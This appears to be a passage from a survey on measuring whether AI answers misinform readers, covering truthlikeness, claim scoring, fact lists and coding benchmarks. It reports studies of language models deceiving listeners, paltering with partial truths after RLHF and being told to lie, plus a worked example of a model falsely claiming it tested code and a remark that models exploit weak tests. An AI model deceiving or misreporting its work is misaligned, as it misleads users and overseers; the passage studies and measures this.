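In the 1970s the philosopher David Miller used a similar point against theories of truthlikeness, or how close a false theory is to the truth. His argument shows that the number of errors can depend on the vocabulary, even when the number of claims stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates it with a case where the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and three forecasters each get something wrong.

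We can define two new words. The weather is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The true state is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Anyone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so we can describe the same states with the new words.

| Forecast | Errors | Same forecast in the new words | Errors |
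|---|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Whether an answer seems to improve a reader's beliefs can depend on which claims the evaluator scores. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and a reader starts with equal credence in all eight combinations of heat, rain and wind. After reading "cold, rainy, windy", she gives that combination a credence of 0.6 and divides the rest equally among the other seven. Her credences in rain and in wind each rise from 0.5 to 0.77, while her credence in heat falls to 0.23. Her total logarithmic score for the three claims, where lower is better, improves from 2.08 to 1.99. If the evaluator instead scores "hot", "Minnesotan" (hot and rainy, or cold and dry) and "Arizonan" (hot and windy, or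 cold and still), her credence in each falls to 0.23 and her total worsens to 4.43. If she had read "cold, dry, still" and updated in the same way, her total would have worsened to 4.43 on the first set of claims and improved to 1.99 on the second.

Scoring the eight joint states would give the same verdict in both vocabularies, but it would treat all three forecasts as equally bad. Counting every consequence of each forecast also fails to separate them. Each forecast implies 128 of the 256 propositions that the eight states can express, and half of those 128 are true. An extractor who kept splitting claims until she had listed all 128 would therefore give every forecast a precision of 50%.

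Logic alone doesn't favor either vocabulary, because someone who grew up with the new words could treat "Minnesotan" as simple and define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan". The same problem arises with ordinary subjects. Suppose a company had revenue of $100 million, costs of $80 million and a profit of $20 million. One answer gives revenue of $120 million and costs of $80 million, and another gives revenue of $120 million and costs of $100 million. If the evaluator checks revenue and costs, the first answer has one error and the second has two. If she checks revenue and profit, the first has two errors, because it implies a profit of $40 million, and the second has one.

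Some philosophers reply that certain words correspond to real divisions in nature and others don't. David Armstrong, for example, thought that we discover which properties are genuine through developed science. This would explain why "rainy" is a better word than "Minnesotan", but anyone who doesn't yet know which properties are genuine would find it hard to estimate closeness to the truth. It also gives little help with the company's accounts, since nothing in science makes costs a more genuine property than profit.

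Pavel Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. On his view, a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities lie next to it. "Cold, rainy, windy" differs from the truth in one respect in the old vocabulary, but its supposed translation differs in three, so they can't be the same possibility. One problem with this reply is that two people could see the same weather, draw the same conclusions from it and still be unable to compare their forecasts. It also doesn't help an evaluator much, because a reader would pack the same clothes after hearing either version.

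An evaluator can instead choose the claims that matter to the reader. A reader deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know about rain. A gardener might water her plants when it is hot and dry, cover them when it is cold and rainy, and otherwise leave them alone. She needs to know whether the weather is Minnesotan, even if she has never heard the word. In the accounts example, a tax inspector may care about profit and a supplier about costs. This approach doesn't show that one vocabulary is correct for everyone, so two readers can get different verdicts on the same answer. That is acceptable for a measure of how an answer affects its readers, provided the evaluator says whose needs she considered.

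### Weighting claims by importance

FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong cause of death. An evaluator who knows what the reader needs can multiply each claim's score by a weight before adding the scores. She should fix the weights before she sees the answer, because if at least one claim improved the reader's score and at least one worsened it, she could choose positive weights that make the answer look either better or worse than no answer overall.

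An evaluator can also use weights to limit the effect of splitting, by assigning them to topics and dividing each topic's weight among its claims. For the bridge sentence, suppose the opening and the main span each get half the weight, and the claim that the bridge exists is grouped with the opening. The lists that gave precisions of 50%, 75%, 83% and 25% now give 50%, 75%, 75% and 50%. The remaining difference comes from counting "it has a main span" as a separate claim, which gives half of that topic's credit for something the reader surely knew.

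### Padding with true claims

A model can raise its precision by adding true statements that nobody needs. *Core* (2024) suggests that it could state obvious facts or repeat the claims it is most likely to have right. The paper proposes keeping only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. When Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze applied this filter to model-written biographies, the average number of claims fell from 43.5 to 24.0, but the score fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%. These models had not been rewarded in training for padding their answers, so the filter should matter more for a model whose developers train it to score well.

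When the evaluator scores the reader's credences, obvious padding adds almost nothing to the total. If she is already 99% sure that the bridge is in California, being told so can improve her logarithmic score by at most 0.01. Repetition doesn't help either, provided the evaluator removes duplicate claims. Obscure truths can raise the total much more. Suppose the answer correctly names the bridge's first toll collector, and the reader's credence in that name rises from 0.01 to 0.95. Her score improves by 4.55, more than twice what she lost by believing the false claim about the record. The reader doesn't need this claim, but a filter that keeps informative claims would keep it, so the evaluator has to give it a low weight.

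Length limits and penalties for repetition don't stop a model from saying less. Min and colleagues note that their measure doesn't account for how much a model leaves out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding precision in training makes models cover fewer facts.

### Claims that depend on each other

Adding scores treats the claims as independent, but claims in an answer often depend on one another. Suppose a model says that the bridge opened in 1936 and was therefore 28 years old when it lost its record in 1964. Both claims are false, but the model made only one mistake. If the reader believes the first claim to degree 0.9 and does the subtraction herself, she will believe the second to the same degree. Each claim then has a logarithmic score of 2.30, and the total of 4.61 counts her error twice.

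The biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that errors tend to occur together. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, answers had about five times as many claims as sentences. If each claim had an independent 72% chance of being correct, only about 20% of five-claim sentences would be entirely correct, but 46% of the sentences in the biographies were. Min and colleagues partly allowed for this by letting annotators mark a fact as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported fact. An evaluator could instead group claims that rest on the same mistake and give the group a single weight.

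An error can also lie in how claims are linked. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that combines facts about two people named Dick Hanley, an American football figure and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each fact about one Dick Hanley or the other, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%. But a reader will assume that it describes one man and believe that the swimmer had a career in football. To catch this error, the evaluator also has to judge the implied claim that all these facts are about the same person.

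### Three rules for an overall verdict

Once every claim has a score, the evaluator needs a rule for judging the whole answer. She could use one of three rules, calling the answer misinformation if it makes the reader less accurate on any claim, if it worsens the sum of the reader's scores, or if it worsens their weighted sum. The table shows the result of each rule for the answer about the bridge, using the credences from the start of this section. It covers two readers, one who wants to drive to Marin County and one who is compiling a list of record spans. Each reader gives a weight of 3 to the claim she needs and 1 to each of the other two.

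| Rule: misinformation if | Driver | Compiler of records |
|---|---|---|
| any claim misleads | misinformation | misinformation |
| the sum worsens | passes: better by 0.71 | passes: better by 0.71 |
| the weighted sum worsens | passes: better by 1.63 | misinformation: worse by 3.18 |

If the true claims are weighted at 1, the answer fails the weighted rule when the claim about the record is weighted above 1.37. Splitting that claim in two can also make the answer fail. If the reader's credence in each half changed as it did for the original claim, the unweighted sum would get worse by 1.24.

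The any-claim rule catches every false claim that the reader comes to believe more strongly, and padding the answer with true claims can't offset a false one. But like the whole-answer partition, it tends to penalize longer answers, because they are more likely to contain at least one false claim that a trusting reader will believe.

The result of the any-claim rule can also depend on how the evaluator splits the answer. Suppose a model says that the bridge opened in 1937 but that it probably no longer has the longest main span. The reader's credence in the year rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and her credence that the bridge still holds the record falls from 0.5 to 0.4. She becomes more accurate on both, because the bridge did open in 1937 and has since lost the record. But the evaluator might instead test the single claim that the bridge opened in 1937 and still holds the record. The reader's credence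 in this false claim rises from 0.05 to 0.36 (treating the two parts as independent), so the answer fails even though the model cast doubt on the false part.

The unweighted sum has the opposite weakness, because enough true claims can offset any false one. An answer could pass if it correctly describes a medicine's history, color and manufacturer but gives a dangerous dose. The weighted sum can prevent this, but only if the evaluator knows beforehand that the dose matters most.

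Bouchard and colleagues faced a similar choice when combining a model's confidence in separate claims into one figure for the whole answer. Using the lowest confidence instead of the average reduced the correlation with the answer's factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The comparison is biased toward averaging because they also measured the answer's accuracy by averaging over its claims. They still suggest using the lowest confidence in high-risk settings, where catching any unsupported claim matters more than estimating average accuracy.

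## Tracking the reader's beliefs on a fixed list of facts

An answer in which every sentence is true can still leave its reader believing something false. Suppose a reader asks about the Golden Gate Bridge and a model replies, "When it opened in 1937, its main span was the longest in the world." The reply doesn't mention that the bridge lost the record in 1964, and many readers will assume that it still holds it. One reader's credences might change like this:

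| Fact | In the answer? | True or false | Reader's credence | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1937 | yes | true | 0.10 to 0.90 | better by 2.20 |
| Its main span was the longest when it opened | yes | true | 0.40 to 0.95 | better by 0.87 |
| Its main span is still the longest | no | false | 0.30 to 0.70 | worse by 0.85 |

Claim-by-claim scoring covers only the first two rows and gives an improvement of 3.06. A fact list can also include the third row, which lowers the improvement to 2.21. Someone compiling a table of current records needs only the third fact, and the answer misinformed her about it.

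The reply "It opened in 1937" also leaves out the lost record, but it gives the reader no new reason to think the record stands. Her credence stays at 0.30, so the reply passes. Skyrms's test and the accuracy test both measure changes in belief, so they detect an omission only when the rest of the answer leads the reader to a conclusion that the missing fact would have prevented.

Checking claims more carefully won't solve this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that readers infer more than a claim strictly supports, and that splitting a claim into parts can preserve its truth while losing what the whole implied. Human fact-checkers already allow for this. According to *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), the American site PolitiFact rates a statement "True" only if there is "nothing significant missing", and "Half True" if it leaves out important details.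 *Beware of deception* (2023) gives the example of a claim that electronic gadgets are mandatory for an e-census. Readers may think they have to buy one, but the government will provide them.

Automated checkers are starting to detect claims that mislead by omission. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, assembled 15,000 political claims and built an add-on that infers what a claim is meant to suggest and estimates how much the omitted evidence matters. It improved the detection of "Half True" claims by up to 16 points on F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, reviewed 50 tests of deception by language models and found that all 50 test for fabrication, while omission and misleading phrasing get much less coverage.

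### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai and colleagues, in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception using a list of *k* facts, each true (1) or false (0). Each utterance affirms, denies or omits each fact. In their theory, the listener is naive and thinks each affirmation or denial is very probably correct. The theory has no rule for what the listener infers from an omission. In the experiments, however, a language model supplies the listener's beliefs after each utterance, and it may draw such inferences.

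Write φ for a fact's truth value, *b* for the listener's credence in it and *n* for the number of times the speaker speaks. Then:

- Distance = |φ₁ − *b*₁| + |φ₂ − *b*₂| + … + |φₖ − *b*ₖ|
- Belief misalignment = (distance at the end − distance at the start) / *n*

A positive result means the listener ended up further from the facts than she started. In one example, a house is big, has a backyard and is in a quiet neighborhood, but has no garage or basement. The buyer starts out believing it has all five features, so her distance is 2. The seller describes the house honestly, and by the third round she has every fact right. Belief misalignment is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67.

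The formula adds up absolute errors, which is not a proper score. A listener who is 70% sure of something has an expected error of 0.42 if she reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Using absolute rather than squared errors can also change whether her beliefs count as more accurate overall. Suppose her error starts at 0.5 on each of two facts, then falls to 0.1 on one and rises to 0.85 on the other. Her total absolute error falls from 1.00 to 0.95, but her total squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

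The two kinds of error are the same if every belief is 0 or 1, as in the conversations that Abdulhai and colleagues print. But if the model rounds beliefs to 0 or 1, a listener whose belief in a falsehood rises from 0.55 to 0.95 shows no change, while one whose belief rises from 0.45 to 0.55 shows the largest change possible.

Dividing by *n* also has a drawback. A speaker who misleads the listener about two facts scores 1 over two utterances and 0.2 over ten, although the listener ends up equally wrong in both cases.

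### Four settings and five measures

Abdulhai and colleagues had pairs of language models hold conversations in four settings.

| Setting | What the speaker wants | What the list covers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| House showing | a buyer to come and see a house | five features, such as a garage | 7,520 |
| Nutrition | a patient to adopt healthier habits | whether each of five habits boosts energy | 7,751 |
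| Charity | a donor to give up a $2 bonus | five facts, such as how many children the charity has helped | 5,814 |
| Deal or No Deal | the best share of some books, hats and balls | what the items are worth to the speaker | 3,372 |

To compare belief misalignment with other measures, they asked 20 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of these conversations, 15 from each setting.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
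|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | change in the distance between beliefs and facts | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | size of each change in belief, in whichever direction | 0.74 |
| Deception count | share of utterances that a judging model calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Falsehood count | share of utterances that a judging model says contain false information | 0.61 |
| Deception rating | a judging model's average rating from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

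Both measures of the listener's beliefs did better than the three that judge the speaker's words. Belief misalignment did best, but with only 60 conversations, its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.87, so its lead over deceptive regret may be due to chance. Deceptive regret is the worse measure in principle, because it treats a corrected mistake like a new one. Its value for the honest conversation about the house is 2, and values in that setting generally range from 0 to 2.5.

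Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceive in about 26% of turns without being instructed to, that models trained with RLHF deceive at an average rate of 43%, and that further training reduced deception by 77.6%. These figures measure different things. The 26% matches the average deception count, which comes from a model judging the text. The 43% matches the average belief misalignment of 0.43, which is a score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, not a share of turns. The 77.6% comes from the house setting alone, where a small Llama model trained to keep belief misalignment low scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. The model trained this way also did worse at the task, with a reward of 0.40 instead of 0.53.

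The rescaling makes the last two figures hard to interpret. Before rescaling, a score of zero means the listener ended up as far from the facts as she began, and a negative score means she learned something. In the house setting, raw scores generally ran from −1 to 0.5. "No change" became 0.67 if the researchers stretched that range evenly over 0 to 1, or 0.5 if they used the formula's theoretical limits. The average for the house setting was 0.42, so in either case buyers ended up better informed on average. A percentage reduction in such a score also depends on where the scale starts.

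Comparisons between models are safer within one setting, where higher scores still mean more misled listeners. In the house setting, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.67, while the untuned version scored only 0.20. In the nutrition setting, tuning lowered the 8B model's score from 0.44 to 0.13. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that this kind of training discourages deception when accuracy is beneficial and encourages it when deception helps the speaker succeed.

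In the house setting, the researchers also told eight models to lie to the buyer. Belief misalignment rose for only three of them, fell for four and stayed the same for one, which should concern anyone who wants to use the measure. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 0.68 with no instruction, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. The researchers suggest that safety training overrode the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest added too many caveats. The scores may also reflect errors in how a model infers what the listener believes.

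### When a model supplies the beliefs and a script supplies the facts

The printed conversations give some support to that second explanation. One of them is meant to show that belief misalignment detects omissions. A charity has no passionate full-time team and hasn't yet helped 100 children, and its worker avoids both subjects. The deception count is 0, while belief misalignment is 0.25. But the donor had both facts wrong before the worker said anything and still does at the end, so the score comes entirely from two other facts. One is that a community kitchen is planned in Kenya. The worker describes it truthfully and at length, yet the donor supposedly no longer believes in it by the end.

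The speaker therefore receives no penalty for leaving a false belief alone. An evaluator who wants to penalize this has to compare the answer with a fuller one the model could have given, as Sobel does, instead of with the reader's prior beliefs.

In a conversation about nutrition, the script says that cutting out all carbohydrates boosts energy, although the general description of the setting lists this as false. The nutritionist warns that it can cause a short-term loss of energy, and the patient stops believing that it boosts energy. The measure counts this change against the nutritionist. The patient also supposedly ends up doubting that exercise boosts energy, even though the nutritionist called it one of the most effective methods and the patient agreed that it has benefits. Those two changes account for the whole score of 0.33.

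Human readers can report their own beliefs, which would remove one source of error. The scripted facts are harder to replace, because they make the list complete by definition. They are also independent of one another, while Abdulhai and colleagues point out that real facts often aren't. A seller who truthfully mentions many bathrooms may lead a buyer to expect many bedrooms, as Dunn's traveller drew false conclusions from a true statement about a hotel's owners. If the evaluator's list includes bathrooms but not bedrooms, the evaluator will record that the buyer's beliefs improved and miss the false belief about bedrooms.

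### A shop with eight attributes per product

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a small world in which the facts are known. In its simulated marketplace, each product has eight attributes, such as whether it supports 5G. The shopper sees only the prices and has to ask an assistant about the rest. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest of three products had the feature the shopper wanted. A second model then recorded whether the assistant claimed that it did. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B made that claim.

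| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The last row describes the assistant's information, but the product itself either has the feature or doesn't. Some of those claims may therefore be true by luck, and an evaluator would need to know whether the product has the feature to say whether a claim misinformed the shopper.

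The first two rows show how reliable the assistant's claims are. Suppose half of all products have the feature and the assistant always knows which. A shopper who believes every claim that a product has the feature would be wrong 12% of the time before RLHF and 41% after. A shopper who knew how often such claims are false would raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.88 before RLHF, but only to 0.59 after.

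A shopper can also choose badly without hearing anything false. Liang and colleagues use "paltering" for misleading people with partial truths, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risk. They estimated how much each of four kinds of misleading language reduced the benefit shoppers got from their choices. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 before RLHF to 0.89 after, when it was the largest of the four, while the loss associated with unverified claims stayed about the same (0.58 and 0.53).

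Yet people hardly agree on which replies contain such language. Agreement among Liang and colleagues' human raters was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a fact list, an evaluator could ask shoppers about all eight attributes before and after the conversation, and wouldn't have to decide whether a reply was selective.

Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index equals one minus the strength of the correlation between a model's credence in a statement and whether the model asserts it, so it does not take the shopper into account. A model that makes claims regardless of its credences scores close to 1. A model that consistently asserts the opposite of what it believes scores close to 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, even though a trusting reader would be worse off with this model than with the first.

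### Where a list for a real question can come from

An expert can write the list. If someone asks about a painkiller, a pharmacist will list the fact that it may be dangerous with alcohol, even if no model mentions it. This is the most direct way to catch omissions, but experts charge for their time and may leave out facts that seem too obvious to list. An evaluator can test for such gaps by showing a few answers to ordinary readers, asking what they conclude, and checking whether the list covers their mistakes.

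Another method is to collect good answers to the same question and use claim extraction to list their main points. Similarly, the system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares a news article with related coverage to find what the article leaves out, or has a language model suggest omissions when there is no such coverage. The system in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact, which an evaluator could turn into a true-or-false question.

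If all the reference answers omit something, though, the list will omit it too. A good answer about the bridge says that it lost the record in 1964 but doesn't state the false conclusion a reader might draw without that fact, so the evaluator still has to think of it. Checking that an answer covers the right topics won't reveal that conclusion. According to *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), misleading omissions in news previews rarely change the topic and instead distort what the story implies.

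*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that language models can often use a message's claim and context to infer how readers will likely interpret it. They were less reliable at identifying how a message misleads, especially when it does so by leaving something out. An evaluator could therefore use a model to propose conclusions that readers might draw, and search outside sources for the missing facts.

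Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, avoid writing a list by drawing questions from existing collections. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Take a question with a known answer, for example from the quiz collection TriviaQA.
2. Turn it into an open request for a paragraph on the subject.
3. Have the model write the paragraph.
4. Ask a reader, who may be a person or another model, to give probabilities for the possible answers to the original question.
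5. Reward the model with the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

The reward is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. Llama 2 7B trained with this reward learned to attach confidence levels to its claims. In a biography of a racing engineer, for example, it gave a 75% chance that he had been a chief designer in Formula 1. Readers' confidence matched their accuracy much better with this model than with versions trained only to be correct, and the readers answered at least as many questions correctly. Human and simulated readers gave similar results. With simulated readers, the gains carried over to science questions and to biomedical questions prepared by experts.

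Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, which suits a study of how well a text conveys confidence. But without a measure of prior beliefs, we can't tell whether an answer moved anyone away from the truth. An evaluator could estimate those beliefs by putting the same questions to people who haven't read the answer. Using a separate group matters more for a fixed list of facts than for claims in the answer, because a reader who has already been asked whether the bridge still holds the record may notice that the answer avoids the subject.

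The logarithmic score becomes infinite when a reader gives the correct answer a probability of zero. Because both human and simulated readers can do this, Band and colleagues used a different measure for their evaluations. An evaluator who keeps the logarithmic score has to set a minimum probability and report it, because the penalty for a confident mistake depends on that minimum. The penalty is 4.61 with a minimum of 0.01 and 6.91 with a minimum of 0.001.

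Sampling makes it hard to tailor answers to particular questions, but a small sample can miss serious errors. If an answer misinforms readers on a fifth of the relevant questions, a random sample of ten has an 11% chance of including none of those questions. Quiz questions may also differ from what readers need to know. Band and colleagues use them as a stand-in for real decisions and suggest that others collect a more representative set.

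### How a biased list would show

In another example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a support agent is selling a laptop that has a good processor and costs under $1,000, but is heavy, has a short battery life and lacks a touchscreen. When the customer asks about a touchscreen, the agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up believing that the laptop has everything she wants. Abdulhai and colleagues score this 0.6 because she is wrong about three of the five facts at the end. The score doesn't depend on what she believed at the start.

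Suppose her credence that the laptop had a given desirable feature rose from 0.5 to 0.9 for each such feature. The table shows how her total logarithmic score changes under three lists.

| List | Change in her score |
|---|---|
| Processor and price | better by 1.18 |
| Battery, weight and touchscreen | worse by 4.83 |
| All five | worse by 3.65 |

The shop would prefer the first list and a competitor the second, but each contains only relevant facts, so neither looks suspicious on its own.

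One way to expose the bias in the shop's list is to score an imaginary reply that claims every desirable feature. This reply is perfectly accurate on the first list, so scores on that list can't separate honest praise from indiscriminate praise. The same reply gets three facts wrong on the list of all five. A hostile list has the opposite flaw, because a reply that denies every desirable feature gets a perfect score.

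In a more general test, the evaluator takes a full and accurate answer, deletes a fact that would change a reader's mind, and shows the two versions to different groups of readers. If those who read the shortened version make worse decisions but score just as well on the listed facts, the list is missing a fact it should include. *Latent Causal Void* cites earlier work that turned real news into misinformation by removing details step by step, and evaluators could use the same technique to create test material.

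The readers who face a decision are the best people to say what it depends on, but they can't list a danger they have never heard of, so an expert should be able to add facts. The model's developer shouldn't see the list before the test, because training on it would teach the model to cover those facts and no others. If people with opposing interests write separate lists and an answer passes on one but fails on the other, the evaluator can publish both and name the facts that made the difference.

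## Judging by whether the answer does the job

A driver who asks a model for directions to Marin County mainly wants to get there, so she may not mind if a correct route comes with the wrong date for the Golden Gate Bridge. An evaluator who shares her priorities can use a task-success partition with the cells "she arrives" and "she doesn't arrive". For a program, the usual cells are "it passes every hidden test" and "it fails at least one". For a car repair, they might be "the car starts" and "the car doesn't start".

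The evaluator still needs to know the reader's credences. If a program fails but the reader became less confident that it would work, perhaps because the model warned her that the code was a rough draft, the program hasn't misinformed her. It gets the same failing benchmark score regardless of her confidence.

### The code, the explanation and the report of testing

A coding answer usually contains several messages, and one test result isn't enough to judge them all. Suppose a reader asks for a program that sorts her photographs by the date she took them. The model supplies the code, explains how it works and says it has tested the program, although it never ran it. The program sorts by the date each file last changed, but it passes the hidden tests because the two dates agree for every photograph in them.

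| Part of the answer | State | True or false | Reader's credence | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code | it passes every hidden test | true | 0.60 to 0.90 | better by 0.41 |
| "It reads the date you took each photograph" | it does so | false | 0.50 to 0.90 | worse by 1.61 |
| "I tested it on sample photographs" | the model did so | false | 0.50 to 0.85 | worse by 1.20 |

Running the tests settles only the first row. Somebody has to read the code to check the explanation, and look at a record of what the model did to check the report of testing. A program may also fail its hidden tests even though the explanation describes it accurately and the model did run the tests it mentioned.

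The rubric in *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has a separate item for invented or misreported test results. An agent's score remains valid unless the false report changed the verdict on the code. This is reasonable for measuring programming ability, but a reader who believed the report would still be misinformed.

Documentation can also fall short when the code passes its tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source projects and reviewed 15 of the results by hand (*Research Update*, 2025). Four of the 15 passed the tests the projects' developers had written, but in three of those four, important documentation was missing or did not meet the project's standards. Four results are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show why an evaluator shouldn't infer from passing tests that the documentation is good.

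### All the tests or a share of them

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), which introduced a large set of programming problems, defines two scores. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every test. The test case average is the share of tests passed on each problem, averaged over all problems. The two scores can differ greatly. A model that passes 33 of 34 tests on every problem gets 0% for strict accuracy and 97% for the test case average, while one that passes every test on half the problems and none on the rest gets 50% on both.

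The APPS paper reports the average share of tests passed because strict accuracy can hide improvement while models are still weak, but it also says that a finished program should handle rare cases. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used only strict accuracy. Partial scores have remained useful on very hard tasks. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 existing programs without seeing the source code. No model fully reproduced any program, so all nine scored zero on strict accuracy, but the best one passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Yang and colleagues warn, however, that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably show how much of a program works.

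The share of tests passed also depends on how many tests cover the same thing. If a program fails one of 34 tests, adding six copies of the failed test lowers its share from 97% to 82.5%. Copying tests doesn't change whether a program passes all of them.

Suppose a program faces 34 tests, the average number in the task Wen and colleagues used, and passes 33. Under each rule below, the reader's credence that the program will pass rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

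| Rule for passing | Result | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Every test | fails | misinformed: worse by 1.61 |
| At least 95% of the tests | passes with 97% | informed: better by 0.59 |
| The two simplest tests | passes, if the failed test is not one of them | informed: better by 0.59 |
| Every test, with no time limit | passes, if it failed only by being too slow | informed: better by 0.59 |
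| A separate partition for each test | 33 passes and one failure | better by 17.79 in total |

An evaluator could also use the number of tests passed, from 0 to 34, as an ordered list of cells. If a reader is certain that the program passes all 34 tests, the penalty under the ranked probability score, before the final division, is 1 point if the program passes 33 and 29 points if it passes 5.

Whichever rule the evaluator chooses, she has to ask readers about the same standard she uses to find the true cell. If that standard is passing 95% of the tests, a reader who says a program will "probably work" hasn't said how likely the program is to pass.

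### Which tests to run, and how long to wait

SWE-bench is a widely used set of tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a problem and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers checked for fairness. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) noticed that the benchmark ran only the test files that developers had changed when they fixed the problem. It could also have run each project's other existing tests. When the researchers ran those too on patches from three systems, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed.

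Time limits can matter even more. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes an early system for solving programming contests. Researchers improved the tests in their own collection, then inspected programs that passed. Only 4% gave wrong results, but 46% were either wrong or too slow. An inefficient program may be useless to someone with 200,000 photographs, even if someone with 200 might not notice the inefficiency. The evaluator should therefore base the time limit on what the reader needs to do.

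### Whether passing means correct

Researchers who study automatic program repair call a patch plausible if it passes a given set of tests. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that correctness is a broader claim, because a finite set of tests covers only some of what a program should do.

An evaluator can avoid the gap by defining the state as "the program passes these tests" and asking the reader how likely that is. The test results then determine the true cell by definition, provided the tests run properly. But a reader usually cares whether the program will work for her, and she might be 95% sure that it passes the tests and only 60% sure that it works. If the state is "the program works", a test result is evidence about the true cell and can be misleading.

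Many wrong programs passed the tests in early benchmarks. The AlphaCode researchers took 50 solved problems from each of several collections and inspected one passing program for each problem. The program was wrong for 60% of the APPS problems, 30% of the HumanEval problems, and 62% of the problems from their own collection before they improved its tests. They had generated up to a million programs per problem, which gave wrong ones many chances to pass, so these rates don't apply to a model that submits a single program. To improve their tests, they altered existing inputs and kept a new one only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems with too few tests.

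Even tests written by experts miss some errors. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) examined 20,375 human-written programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. Coding agents were given each problem and one correct solution, and wrote new tests without seeing the site's own. A program counted as faulty only if it failed on an input that the problem allowed. Independent correct solutions supplied the expected output. One agent's tests exposed 589 faulty programs (2.9%), and five agents together exposed 906 (4.4%). The researchers left out slow programs because they couldn't tell whether the problem's author had meant to reject them.

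Wang and colleagues generated tests to compare AI-written patches that had already passed testing with the developers' own fixes, and found that 29.6% behaved differently. They inspected 77 of these differing patches, and only 28.6% were certainly wrong. A patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be good, so an evaluator who treats every difference as an error will count some good patches as misinformation.

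*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified by covering more of the relevant code and by writing subtly wrong patches for the new tests to catch. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or 19.8%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, 25 patches failed only when a database password was something other than text, such as a number. A user whose passwords are all text would never see that failure, so whether the patches are wrong depends on which users the evaluator has in mind.

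*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) objects that tests based on a reference solution can penalize choices that the task left open. Its system starts from the task's instructions. An AI agent looks for requirements that a patch may violate and writes a test for each. The system keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it, and a second agent checks that the instructions call for the behavior being tested. Across five benchmarks, 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) failed at least one such test. DeepSWE alone accounts for 1,240 of these failures. The rate was 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The Verified rate is far below the 19.8% that Yu and colleagues found on the same tasks, but the two audits covered patches from different systems.

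Models can also pass tests by exploiting weaknesses in them instead of doing the task.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Audits by OpenAI show that a benchmark's tests often require more than its instructions do, though Yao and colleagues assume that they never do. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the code, such as a function called "get_annotation" that the instructions didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions didn't request.

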